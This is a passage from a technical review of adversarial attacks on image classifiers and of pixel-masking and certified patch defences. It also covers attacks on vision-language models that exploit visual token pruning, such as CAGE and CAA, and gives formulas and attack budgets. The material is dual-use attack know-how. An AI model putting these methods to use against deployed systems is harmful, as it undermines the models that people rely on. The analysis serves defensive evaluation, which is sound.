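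$$\frac{739}{784}\times\frac{738}{783}\times\cdots\times\frac{732}{777}\approx 0.622,$$

so $\Delta\approx 0.378$. The correct label needs more than 87.8% of the votes on the clean picture to be safe against any change to 8 pixels. With 12 attacked pixels, $\Delta$ is 0.51 and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Keeping fewer pixels lowers $\Delta$, but each vote becomes less reliable. With only five pixels kept, accuracy on clean digits was 32%.

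There are too many possible subsets to count every vote, so Levine and Feizi estimate $p$ from 10,000 random subsets. Each guarantee holds with 95% confidence. They encode a grey value $s$ as the pair $(s,1-s)$ and a missing pixel as $(0,0)$, which no real pixel can have.

The median guarantee in the following table is the number of pixels that can be changed in each picture with at least half of the test pictures still certain to be labelled correctly.

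| Dataset | Pixels kept | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.72% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.02% | 78.25% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.15% | 61.00% | 16 pixels |

The guarantee is a lower limit on the number of pixels an attacker must change. On 275 MNIST pictures, an attack that uses no gradients had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat the defence, compared with 9 for an undefended network. The true limit for a typical digit therefore lies between the guaranteed 8 pixels and 31.

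On ImageNet, the median guarantee among correctly classified pictures was 33 pixels. The formula allows at most 34 with these settings, so a better classifier could hardly extend the guarantee for those pictures.

The guarantee is useless against attacks that may change every pixel. Once $r$ exceeds $d-k$, every subset contains an attacked pixel and $\Delta$ equals 1. The formula considers only how many pixels change, so a change of 1/255 counts as much as a change from black to white. FGSM and PGD, which can change every pixel, are therefore far outside the limit.

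### Exhaustive masking against patches

A square patch 32 pixels wide contains 1,024 pixels, about 30 times the limit for ImageNet. But those pixels lie together, so one mask can cover them all. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses such masks to give a guarantee against a square patch anywhere in the picture. Unlike concept-based masking, it never estimates where the patch is.

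The defender must assume a maximum patch size and choose masks so that every patch up to that size fits entirely under at least one of them. For a picture 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, the standard setting uses 36 overlapping masks in a six-by-six grid. Each mask is 64 pixels wide and hides about 8% of the picture.

One round of masking isn't enough to find the correct label. The mask that covers the patch should give the correct label, but the attacker may control the predictions under the other 35. The majority label could be wrong, and so could some of the minority ones. PatchCleanser therefore proceeds as follows:

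1. Classify the picture under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority label, keep it in place and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all the resulting labels agree with the minority label, return it.
3. If no minority label passes, return the majority label.

The guarantee applies to a picture if the classifier labels its clean version correctly under every pair of masks. The proof considers the ways in which the defence could return a wrong label:

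- *In step 1*, all the labels would have to agree on the wrong one. But one mask covers the patch, and the picture under that mask contains only clean pixels, so its label is correct.
- *In step 2*, a wrong minority label would have to survive every second mask. One of those covers the patch and brings back the correct label, which breaks the agreement.
- *In step 3*, the majority label would have to be wrong, which makes the correct label a minority one. But the mask that covers the patch would already have passed step 2, because adding a second mask to a clean picture leaves the label correct.

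Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that meet this condition. It is a lower limit on accuracy against any attacker, including an adaptive one, who uses a single patch of the assumed size.

On ImageNet, with a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the picture, Xiang and colleagues report 62.1% certified accuracy, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below that of the classifier without the defence. For a patch 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the picture, certified accuracy was 20.5%. In a test on 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each and 63.2% against a single patch of 2%.

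The defence took about 0.67 seconds per picture. With fewer and larger masks, this fell to 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

Checking the condition requires the clean picture and its true label, so certified accuracy describes results on a test set and doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for an incoming picture. Using the predicted label instead doesn't solve this. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that if a patch has changed the label of a certified picture, the patched picture cannot pass the same check. Their method combines up to four masks and can certify some patched pictures. They report a success rate of 35.1% on ImageNet with a patch 16 pixels wide.

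### CertMask and its voting rule

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of masking instead of two. It arranges the masks so that exactly $k$ of them cover any possible patch, with $k=6$ in the main experiments. If the predicted labels disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

Lyu and colleagues claim 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch, with 84.5% clean accuracy. Their theorems prove that the masks cover every patch position often enough, but not that the vote recovers the correct label. Suppose the six masks that cover the patch give "dog" and the attacker makes all the others give "cat". The rule correctly returns "dog" because that label has exactly six votes. But if a seventh mask, which hides most of the patch, also gives "dog", no label has exactly six votes and the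 rule returns "cat".

CertMask's 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence that only detects patches. CertMask's figure may reflect correct predictions under single masks, which are enough to reveal an attack but not to recover the label. Until someone proves the voting rule sound, about 65% is a safer estimate of the current level, since Lyu and colleagues cite 64.9% for MSGreedyCutout, another certified defence.

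The claim that CertMask is faster than PatchCleanser is also doubtful. For a 2% patch, CertMask uses masks 48 pixels wide, and the paper's formula then gives $42\times 28=1{,}176$ masks. PatchCleanser needs 36 masks for most clean images and at most about 1,300 in total.

### Scattered gaps and solid masks

Both kinds of defence depend on redundancy in the picture, but a classifier can recognise a picture with scattered gaps and still fail when a solid mask covers part of it. When Hosseini and colleagues dropped 90% of the colour values from pictures of traffic signs, accuracy fell by only about 4 points, because the remaining values still outlined each symbol. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena and Verma (2026) applied PatchCleanser to the same dataset. With normally trained classifiers, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the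 pictures, because one mask can hide the small central symbol that distinguishes one sign from another.

They then trained the classifiers on pictures covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, with extra weight on the centre of the sign. This raised the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 4.8% to 60.0%. Against real patches made for each picture, accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 74.6% for normal training. The classifier had presumably learned to use what remained visible around the mask.

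### Random selection compared with selection by importance

If the defence chooses pixels at random, the attacker cannot influence which ones it keeps. Levine and Feizi's guarantee relies on this, because the chance of drawing an attacked pixel must not depend on the value the attacker gives it. But random removal is as likely to delete a useful pixel as a useless one, and on average it leaves the attacked share of the remaining pixels unchanged.

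The earlier linear example shows both effects. Suppose a defence keeps each of the 1,000 pixels with 10% probability, sets the rest to mid-grey, and takes a majority vote over many draws. Under the L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.12, the classifier outputs "dog" for a draw only if it includes at least two of the ten heavy pixels. This happens in about 26% of draws, so the vote is "cat". Deleting the light pixels restored "dog" against the same attack.

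The L0 attack, which changes six heavy pixels, gives the opposite result. Just over half the draws contain none of the six, and "dog" wins with about 66% of the votes. The attacker now has to change nine heavy pixels instead of six, whereas deleting the light pixels didn't help against this attack.

On average, random removal alone does not help a linear classifier when the attacker can change every pixel. The improvement Hosseini and colleagues found under an L-infinity budget probably comes more from training on sparse images, which changes what the network learns. Many filters in their network's first layer put most of their weight on a single central pixel, as also happens in networks adversarially trained on MNIST.

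## Attacks confined to the pixels a defence keeps

When a defence keeps the pixels that an importance map ranks highest, instead of a random set, an attacker who knows the rule can compute the map and change only those pixels. This attack can often succeed against networks without adversarial training, but it usually needs larger changes to each pixel, or more computation, than an attack on the whole picture. How much more depends on the budget and on which pixels the defence keeps.

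### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let the mask $m$ be 1 at the kept pixels and 0 elsewhere. The attacker solves the usual problem, but with the perturbation forced to zero outside the mask:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(\theta,\,x+m\odot\delta,\,y)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|m\odot\delta\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

PGD needs only one change to attack just the pixels a defence keeps. After each step, the attacker resets the perturbation to zero outside a mask of those pixels. The mask could instead mark the image tokens that a vision-language model keeps.

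Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) report in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces $L_p$ Norms of Adversarial Examples* that confined attacks on ImageNet pictures needed significantly smaller changes than unconfined ones under L0, L2 and L-infinity, depending on the region. Their unconfined attacks probably changed the pictures more than necessary. An attacker who may change the whole picture can also choose any confined perturbation, so the best unconfined attack never needs a larger change than the best confined one.

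The formula above leaves the pixels outside the mask at their clean values. A defence replaces them with other values $r$, so an attacker who takes this into account maximises

$$J\big(\theta,\;m\odot(x+\delta)+(1-m)\odot r,\;y\big).$$

The two problems can have different answers, because deleting pixels also changes how strongly the picture supports the correct label. The experiments below mostly solve the first, so they measure what an attacker can do by changing chosen pixels and leaving the rest of the picture intact.

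### How the budget changes the difficulty

For small perturbations, a network behaves roughly like a linear classifier. Its weights $w$ are the gradient of the margin, the difference between the correct label's score and the score of its nearest rival. If $w_K$ is the part of $w$ at the kept pixels, confining the attack to them multiplies the change needed by

$$\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w_K\|_1}\ \text{ under L-infinity},\qquad \frac{\|w\|_2}{\|w_K\|_2}\ \text{ under L2}.$$

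The table below gives these factors for a random mask and for one that keeps the pixels with the largest gradients, assuming that gradient sizes follow an exponential distribution.

| Share of pixels kept | Random, L-infinity | Random, L2 | Largest gradients, L-infinity | Largest gradients, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

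Keeping the pixels with the largest gradients therefore hardly hinders an L2 attacker, as in the earlier linear example.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved a related result for L2 attacks confined to $m$ random directions out of $d$. The change needed to fool the classifier grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/m}$, so an attacker with only 1% of the directions needs a change about ten times as large. The result also holds approximately for networks whose decision boundaries are not too curved. But each random direction mixes all the pixels, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a mask.

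If an attacker has an L0 budget, which limits the number of pixels changed, being confined to the kept pixels is no handicap when they include the ones the attacker would have chosen. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) changed one pixel out of 1,024 and fooled one network on 35.2% of pictures and another on 31.4%. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) found that the same change often still worked at a nearby pixel. Deleting the altered pixel would therefore leave the attacker with nearby substitutes.

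These substitutes can also lie further apart. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) divided CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures into regions and searched within them for one-pixel attacks. They found vulnerable pixels in several regions of a picture.

### Attacks on the highest-ranked pixels

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, come close to testing a defence that keeps the pixels with the largest gradients. Their attack ranks the pixels of the clean picture by the gradient of the margin and works through them in that order. At each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering the red, green and blue values by the full budget, and keeps the best one if it reduces the margin.

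This attack had full access to the network and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. It succeeded on 50.3% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures when it could change only the top 10% of pixels, on 90.3% with the top 30%, and on 98.6% with the top 50%.

Ordinary networks are so easy to fool that even a poor choice of pixels often works. In a test on ImageNet, the attack could use at most 20,000 queries (runs of the classifier). Each pixel took eight queries, so the attack could change at most 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, or 5%. It fooled a ResNet-50 on 86.1% of pictures when it followed the gradient ranking, and on 54.9% when it took the pixels in random order.

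Adversarial training makes the attack much less successful. Against three adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on only 14% to 21% of pictures, even without a limit on the number of pixels. *GreedyPixel* reports results for the top 10%, 30% and 50% of pixels only for a network without this training.

Other experiments chose the pixels differently. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) confined attacks on Inception v3 to the centres of 50 ImageNet pictures. *SpotOn* (Khare, Lakara and colleagues) used Grad-CAM to choose the pixels and attacked VGG19 on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. *PoI+NBU* (Mancellari, Topal and Leprévost, 2025) used BagNet, a separate network, to find the pixels most relevant to the true label and those most relevant to the attacker's target label, and attacked both groups.

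| Attack | Pixels changed | L-infinity budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and Gujral, PGD | Central 50% | 0.02 | Fooled the network on 84% of pictures |
| Reddy and Gujral, PGD | Central 25% | 0.02 | Fooled the network on 36% of pictures |
| Khare and colleagues | 34.8%, with weaker noise elsewhere | 0.1 | Cut accuracy from 92% to 10.5% |
| Mancellari and colleagues | 70.4% on average | 16/255 | Produced the target label for 56 of 100 pictures |

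Reddy and Gujral's figures may be too high for the stated budget. They report that the range of values in the PGD perturbation, from lowest to highest, grew by 289% when they confined the attack to a quarter of the picture. A single PGD step of 0.01 gives a range of 0.02, and the budget allows at most 0.04, so the range could have grown by at most 100%. The C&W attack, which penalises the size of the change instead of capping it, succeeded on 72% of pictures when confined to the central quarter and 82% when it could change the whole picture.

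SpotOn's result is weak evidence about confined attacks, because this version also changes all the other pixels by a third of the budget. That change is about 8.5/255, twice what *GreedyPixel* allowed at any pixel. FGSM on the whole picture reduced accuracy to 8%, only slightly lower than SpotOn did. Two other versions of SpotOn leave the other pixels unchanged and would be a better test.

The attack by Mancellari and colleagues could use most of the picture, and it rarely succeeded when they used less than the top 10% of pixels for each label. It is an evolutionary search that relies only on the network's outputs, so an attacker with access to gradients could probably do better.

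### Few pixels and kept pixels

A typical attack changes far more pixels than it needs to. Zhao, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack with Fewer Pixels*, started from finished attacks and looked for the part that did the work. They trained a network to score how vulnerable each pixel of a clean picture is, used the scores to choose a selection mask $Z$, and applied the original perturbation only there:

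$$x^{\text{new}}=x+Z\odot(x^{\text{adv}}-x).$$

In two examples, a tenth of PGD's perturbation was enough to produce the same wrong label. Across their experiments overall, the researchers claim a much smaller reduction, to 70% of the original number of changed pixels, with no loss of success.

Newer attacks search directly for a small set of pixels to change. This problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in every case, so the attacks use approximations. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) groups neighbouring pixels so that the changes form clusters, and reports 100% success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The task is harder when the changes must also be hard to see. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) favours textured areas, where changes are less noticeable, and reports success rates of 50% to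 70% against standard networks.

These results don't settle whether an attack can succeed by changing only the pixels a defence keeps, because a sparse attack chooses which pixels to change. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the network labelled an attacked image of a dog as a deer, and the changes seemed to form faint antlers. Antlers would appear above the dog's head, probably on background that a defence would delete.

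Xu and colleagues found that an attack confined to the pixels where the perturbation had the most effect could succeed with far fewer pixels and no larger a change, but one confined to the region that most supported the true label needed a much larger change. The unconfined attack had worked partly by raising the target label's score, using pixels outside that region.

*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* gives the mathematical reason. The 2020 paper shows that the direction of the smallest perturbation depends on the gradients of two labels, the true one and the closest competitor. In the linear approximation, with scores $f_y$ and $f_j$, the best L2 attack moves the picture along

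$$\nabla f_j(x)-\nabla f_y(x).$$

A map of pixel importance for the true label reflects only the gradient of that label's score, so a defence that uses it may delete pixels where the gradient of the competing label's score is large. This is the best argument for pixel removal in these experiments. It also limits what *GreedyPixel* shows, because a ranking based on the margin includes pixels that favour the competing label, which such a defence may delete.

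The advantage may be smaller against an untargeted attack. If the regions for two labels overlap, one change can lower the true label's score and raise the other's, and an untargeted attacker can choose such a label. A large perturbation budget also helps the attacker. *CAMERAS* (2021), which introduces a more detailed kind of class activation map, reports that PGD confined to the map's high-importance regions fooled the classifier as often as unconfined PGD at 12/255. An ordinary network has little robustness at that budget, so the result doesn't rule out the larger effect that Xu and colleagues found.

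### Visible noise away from the object

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) placed the attack on pixels that a defence would probably delete. They replaced a 42-by-42-pixel square near a corner of an ImageNet picture, about 2% of its area, with visible noise that didn't cover the main object. In the first experiment, the noise could take values outside the range of a real picture.

Noise made for one picture and one position caused Inception v3 to predict the target label in 91% of cases, and some wrong label in 98%. Moving the noise by a single pixel restored the original label. Noise trained on many pictures and positions at once, with its values kept within the normal range, produced the target label in 74.1% of attempts when placed in the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures.

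Deleting the background would remove this noise, but an attacker who knew about the deletion could move the noise onto the object. It would then cover part of what the picture shows.

Karmon and colleagues also looked at which parts of an attacked picture would have to change to correct the label. They took gradient steps over the whole picture, either towards the original label or away from the attack's target label, and added up the changes at each pixel. There was often as much change outside the noise as inside it, and in some pictures the noisy area was almost blank on the resulting map.

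This differs from Hayes's finding that patches produce dense clusters in saliency maps. One possible reason is that the network's response to the noise had levelled off, leaving the gradient there close to zero. A defence that deletes the pixels with the largest gradients could then leave the noise in place, although an occlusion test might still detect it.

### Changing which pixels the defence keeps

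An attacker can also try to alter the importance map, so that the defence deletes useful pixels or keeps harmful ones. If the mask $m(x)$ depends on the incoming picture, the classifier receives

$$z_i=m_i(x)\,x_i+\big(1-m_i(x)\big)\,r_i .$$

For fixed replacement values, the effect of changing pixel $j$ on position $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}=m_i\,\mathbb 1[i=j]+(x_i-r_i)\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

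The first term covers changes to the kept pixels, and the second covers changes to the mask. An attack that treats the mask as constant leaves out the second term.

Most defences use a cut-off, so a pixel's mask value jumps from 0 to 1 and the second term is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can use BPDA to replace the jump with a smooth curve. If the map is itself a gradient, the attacker also needs second derivatives. These are zero almost everywhere in a network whose units either pass their input on or output zero, but the attacker can replace those units with a smooth approximation. Grad-CAM is easier to attack in this respect because it also depends directly on the feature maps.

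In the linear example, manipulating the map gains the attacker very little. A gradient map can't change, since the weights are fixed. Suppose the defence instead keeps the ten pixels whose contributions are largest in absolute value. If the attacker lowers every pixel by 0.477, each heavy pixel contributes 0.023 and each light one about −0.0234. The defence then keeps ten light pixels, and the label becomes "cat". To change the label through the heavy pixels alone, the attacker would have to lower each by just over 0.5. In a deep network, a small perturbation can also change the gradients, so manipulating the map may be much easier.

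Ordinary attacks affect importance maps even though they are not designed to change them. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, compared gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps before and after attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A pixel attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, shifted the maps either towards or away from the altered pixels. Most of the shift was in the map for the wrong label, while the true label's map changed little.

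PGD instead made the gradient maps more diffuse and strongly distorted the true label's Grad-CAM map, but the predicted label's Grad-CAM map stayed in roughly the same region. A defence that keeps the region supporting the predicted label would therefore tend to keep the altered pixels in some pixel attacks. Under PGD, it would keep roughly the original region, along with the perturbation there. These are visual comparisons of example pictures, so they don't show how often a defence would choose the wrong pixels.

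An attacker can still alter the map when a separate network computes it. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (2019) attacks networks that predict which regions people notice. The attack adds a sparse, barely visible perturbation that makes the network's internal features for one picture resemble those for a second, so the map highlights the second picture's salient regions. PiCANet, which Tran and colleagues used to decide how hard to compress each block, is a network of this general type.

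*Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) studies a network that estimates distances from a single photograph, with a second network that predicts which pixels matter. An IFGSM attack with a budget of 0.1 altered the second network's maps of important pixels even though it targeted only the first network. A version of the second network intended to resist attacks was much more stable.

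The same paper proposes that attacks work by changing non-salient pixels. But the IFGSM perturbations looked random and unrelated to the saliency maps. The paper attributes this to the attack's budget, which limits the size of the changes but not their number.

### What a fair test needs

A test of pixel removal should begin with a fixed-mask attack, in which the experimenter computes the mask from the clean picture, holds it constant, and lets the attacker change only the kept pixels. The classifier should already be trained on pictures with missing pixels, so that errors caused by the deletion itself don't count as successful attacks. Because the mask is the one the defence would choose without interference, low robust accuracy in this test means that the defence would fail even if attackers couldn't influence the mask.

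An attack confined to the pixels a defence keeps may need many more steps than usual. Reddy and Gujral found that PGD took about 24 times as many steps when it could change only the central quarter of the image as when it could change the whole image. Stopping the attack after the usual number of steps would make the defence look stronger than it is.

The next attack should include the mask computation. The defence recomputes the mask from the attacked picture, and the attacker uses a smooth substitute for that computation to find changes that affect the mask. Some runs should start from the result of the fixed-mask attack, and a picture should count as correctly classified only if every attack fails. The experimenter should also record where the successful perturbations lie, which Athalye and Carlini did not do when they broke pixel deflection.

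Both attacks need to be run at several L-infinity, L2 and L0 budgets, because the same mask can hinder an L-infinity attacker much more than an L2 attacker.

Tests should also vary the number of deleted pixels. *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme* (2022) removed part of the perturbation from attacked pictures and found that, for most attacks, at least 60% of it had to be removed before accuracy improved much. C&W attacks failed more easily, so a test that relied on them would make the defence look stronger than it is.

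Finally, the experimenter should delete the same number of pixels at random, in similarly shaped groups and with the same replacement values. The attacker must know this random mask as well, or the control will benefit from secrecy. In the linear example, a defence that keeps the ten heavy pixels withstands an L-infinity change of up to 0.5. Ten pixels chosen at random include no heavy ones about 90% of the time, and a change of just over 0.01 then flips the label. If a real defence withstands no larger a change than its random control, its importance map isn't adding any protection.

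## Discarding image tokens in vision-language models

Many systems now discard parts of a picture to save computation, not to stop attacks. A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Its vision encoder splits the picture into patches and turns each one into a vector, called a token. A language model then processes these image tokens together with the tokens for the question. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied model, produces 576 image tokens per picture, and newer models can produce thousands. The computation needed to compare tokens with one another grows with the square of their number, so engineers often drop the image tokens that score lowest on some measure of importance.

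This is close to what a pixel-removal defence does, so it might also protect the model. Papers from 2026 disagree about whether it does.

### Scoring tokens by attention

In each layer of the language model, every token takes in information from the tokens before it. Attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, set how much it takes from each. FastV, a common pruning method, treats the attention that an image token receives as its importance:

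$$s_j=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}a_{ij}.$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to image token $j$, and $R$ is a set of later tokens. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, describe $R$ as all the tokens after the image token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, use only the last text token. FastV ranks the image tokens at an early layer, often the second, and drops the lowest-ranked ones from all later layers.

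Zhang and colleagues measured how discarding image tokens affects accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. LLaVA answered 97.8% correctly with all its image tokens, 95.2% with half of them, 88.4% with a fifth and 74.0% with a tenth. Accuracy collapsed when they kept the lowest-scoring tokens instead, so on clean pictures the score does find tokens that accuracy depends on.

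A token with a low score can still be useful. Kim and colleagues distinguish "alive" tokens, which carry the content of a particular picture, from "sink" tokens, which attract attention whatever the picture shows, and "dead" tokens, which look much the same in every picture. FastV tends to keep sink tokens. Protecting dead tokens from pruning sometimes improved accuracy. Each dead token receives little attention, but there are so many that their combined share is noticeable.

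### Discarded tokens and deleted pixels

Deleting a pixel before classification removes its content from everything the network computes. A system usually discards a token much later, after the vision encoder has mixed information between patches. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *V-Attack* that this mixing gives patch tokens context from the whole picture. If pruning happens inside the language model, the question's tokens have also attended to every image token in earlier layers.

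Discarding background tokens can leave much of an attack's effect in place if the tokens have already mixed. Suppose 80% of the tokens show background, and an attack shifts each of them by 1 but leaves the object's tokens alone. Each layer then replaces every token with 90% of itself plus 10% of the average of all tokens. The object's tokens shift by 0.08 after one layer and by 0.52 after ten. Discarding every background token after the tenth layer doesn't undo the shift of 0.52. Real attention mixes tokens much less evenly, but it can also spread an attack from the background to the object's tokens.

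The mixing of information between tokens helps accuracy because useful content from a discarded patch can survive in other tokens, but it is a drawback for a defence because the perturbation can survive too. A vision transformer that leaves out patches before its first layer avoids this problem.

### Gains on hallucination tests

In July 2026, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, reported that pruning can make a model more reliable. They suggest that some image tokens match poorly with anything the language model learned from text, and that these tokens make its output unpredictable. Their method, OOD-VTP, gives each image token a distance from the text:

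$$D_j=\min_{i\in S}(-a_{ij})=-\max_{i\in S}a_{ij},$$

where $S$ is the last half of the text tokens. It removes the tokens with the largest distances, so an image token survives if at least one of those text tokens attends to it strongly. Despite the name, this distance is another attention score, and it differs from FastV's mainly in using the strongest of many weights.

The choice of layer matters at least as much. Qwen-2.5-VL's language model has 28 layers, and pruning in layers 14 to 21 helped most on HallusionBench, a set of questions about charts, illusions and other pictures that are easy to misread. OOD-VTP also raised refusal rates on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to draw harmful answers from a model. FastV raised them nearly as much once Gu and colleagues moved it to the same middle layers.

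They explain why the middle layers work best by the average distance between image and text tokens, which is smallest there. But the best layer varied widely between tests. For picture captions, it was layer 6 on Qwen and layer 5 on a second model, LLaVA-OneVision. The explanation doesn't cover these results.

A hallucination is a statement that the image doesn't support. The table gives the results for Qwen. VTW, one of the comparison methods, removes the image tokens partway through the language model.

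| Test | All tokens | OOD-VTP | FastV | VTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object | 23.43% | 15.43% | 22.57% | 14.57% |
| HallusionBench accuracy | 59.73% | 60.48% | 53.49% | 43.54% |
| POPE accuracy | 84.36% | 85.03% | 78.60% | 65.39% |

The gain on HallusionBench is only 0.75 points, or five of the test set's roughly 666 questions. Gu and colleagues also tried layer 14 as a single setting for several tests, and with it the gain was two questions. On LLaVA-OneVision, OOD-VTP lowered accuracy from 52.68% to 51.74%.

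The caption result is more substantial. The percentages fit a test set of 350 captions, in which case the number with an invented object fell from 82 to 54. On LLaVA-OneVision the share fell from 28.57% to 25.43%. However, VTW did slightly better than OOD-VTP on Qwen's captions, though far worse on both sets of questions. A model given less of a picture may mention only the obvious objects and so have fewer chances to invent one. Counting the real objects mentioned in the captions would help to rule this out.

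These hallucination tests show that discarding some tokens need not reduce a model's accuracy and sometimes improves it slightly. None of them involves an attacker, so they don't show whether discarding tokens also defends against adversarial perturbations.

### CAGE: aiming at the tokens that survive

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has the vision encoder but doesn't know the language model or the pruning method. VEAttack, an earlier attack of this kind, changes the image to move the encoder's tokens as far as possible from their clean values. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran VEAttack on LLaVA with VisionZip, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention in the vision encoder and merges the rest into a few extra tokens.

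The tokens that ranked highest on the attacked images were also the most distorted, so pruning kept them and discarded cleaner ones, which is the opposite of what a defence needs.

They then changed the attack so that it counted only the distortion of the top-ranked tokens. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Tokens attacked | Model keeps 192 | Model keeps 64 | Model keeps 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
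| All 576 | 55.7% | 53.5% | 49.7% |
| Top 192 | 50.7% | 48.8% | 45.3% |
| Top 64 | 53.2% | 48.7% | 44.7% |
| Top 16 | 60.4% | 56.0% | 44.4% |

An attack aimed at roughly the tokens that survive pruning lowered accuracy by about five points more than an attack on all tokens. Accuracy under attack also falls from left to right in the first row, as fewer tokens are kept. This isn't clear evidence that pruning makes the model more vulnerable to attack, because accuracy on clean images also falls with fewer tokens.

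An attacker who doesn't know how many tokens the model keeps can still estimate which ones will survive. CAGE treats the number kept, $K$, as random and weights each token's distortion by its chance of survival:

$$\pi_i=P(K>r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the token's rank, counting from zero. If every number from 32 to 192 is equally likely, the top 32 tokens always survive and the 112th survives about half the time. A further term in the attack pushes the most distorted tokens up the ranking. Across five pruning methods and three datasets, CAGE lowered accuracy more than VEAttack did.

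CAGE can change any pixel, including those in patches whose tokens the model will discard. The encoder mixes information between patches, so those changes can still affect the tokens that the model keeps. CAGE's success therefore doesn't show that an attacker could succeed by altering only the patches whose tokens are kept.

Gu and colleagues later tested CAGE on Qwen with GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Accuracy fell from 60.27% to 39.16% with all tokens kept, from 56.46% to 35.72% with FastV, and from 60.53% to 39.70% with OOD-VTP. The loss was about 21 points each time, so pruning did not noticeably change the model's vulnerability on this test.

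### Attacking the ranking

The Compression-Aware Attack (CAA), from *Less Is More*, exploits the pruning step. Before building it, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to images and found that the ranking of tokens changed a good deal. They then gave the model noisy images but made it keep the tokens it would have kept for the clean ones. Accuracy returned almost to its clean level, which showed that the noise had done most of its damage by changing which tokens were kept.

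Here, even noise that nobody had designed to affect the selection disturbed it. This is directly relevant to the claim that a defence can find the unimportant pixels from the attacked picture alone.

CAA alters only the patches that rank lowest on the clean picture. It raises their tokens above the useful ones and distorts their content, so the model discards what it needs and keeps the altered patches. The attacker knows the model, the pruning layer and the share of tokens kept. In the main test, FastV kept 20% of the tokens at layer 2, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, four times the budget common in tests on CIFAR-10. The results on POPE were as follows:

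| Model | Clean, all tokens | Clean, pruned | Attacked, all tokens | Attacked, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 97.75% | 88.42% | 91.96% | 36.33% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 90.03% | 81.99% | 90.45% | 36.31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 95.50% | 81.99% | 87.46% | 6.11% |

Zhang and colleagues measure the effect as the share of clean accuracy a model retains under attack without pruning, minus the share it retains with pruning. For LLaVA this is 94.1% minus 41.1%, or 53 points. The average over all models, datasets and pruning methods was 47.61 points, compared with 2.36 for random noise. The gap also grew as the model kept fewer tokens, from 29 points with half the tokens to 77 with a tenth for LLaVA on POPE.

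Qwen's 6.11% is far below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. Either the altered tokens push the model towards the wrong answer, or most of the questions had the same correct answer and the model gave the other one whenever the evidence was missing.

Without pruning, the useful patches are still there, and later layers can return their attention to them. With pruning, the loss is permanent.

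CAA lies by design on pixels of low clean importance, the situation that pixel removal is meant for. Zhang and colleagues tried masking regions of the picture as a defence, using the ranking from a reference model to choose the regions. These are the accuracies with pruning:

| Regions masked | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.08% | 33.65% |
| Lowest-ranked by LLaVA | 83.62% | 34.23% |
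| Lowest-ranked by Qwen | 80.64% | 39.84% |
| Random | 81.92% | 40.35% |
| Highest-ranked by LLaVA | 65.54% | 66.85% |

Masking the lowest-ranked regions barely helped, probably because the altered patches no longer rank low on the attacked picture. Random masking worked at least as well. Masking the highest-ranked regions showed the conflict between clean and attacked importance most clearly, since it removed most of the attack's effect but lowered the score on clean pictures by almost 19 points.

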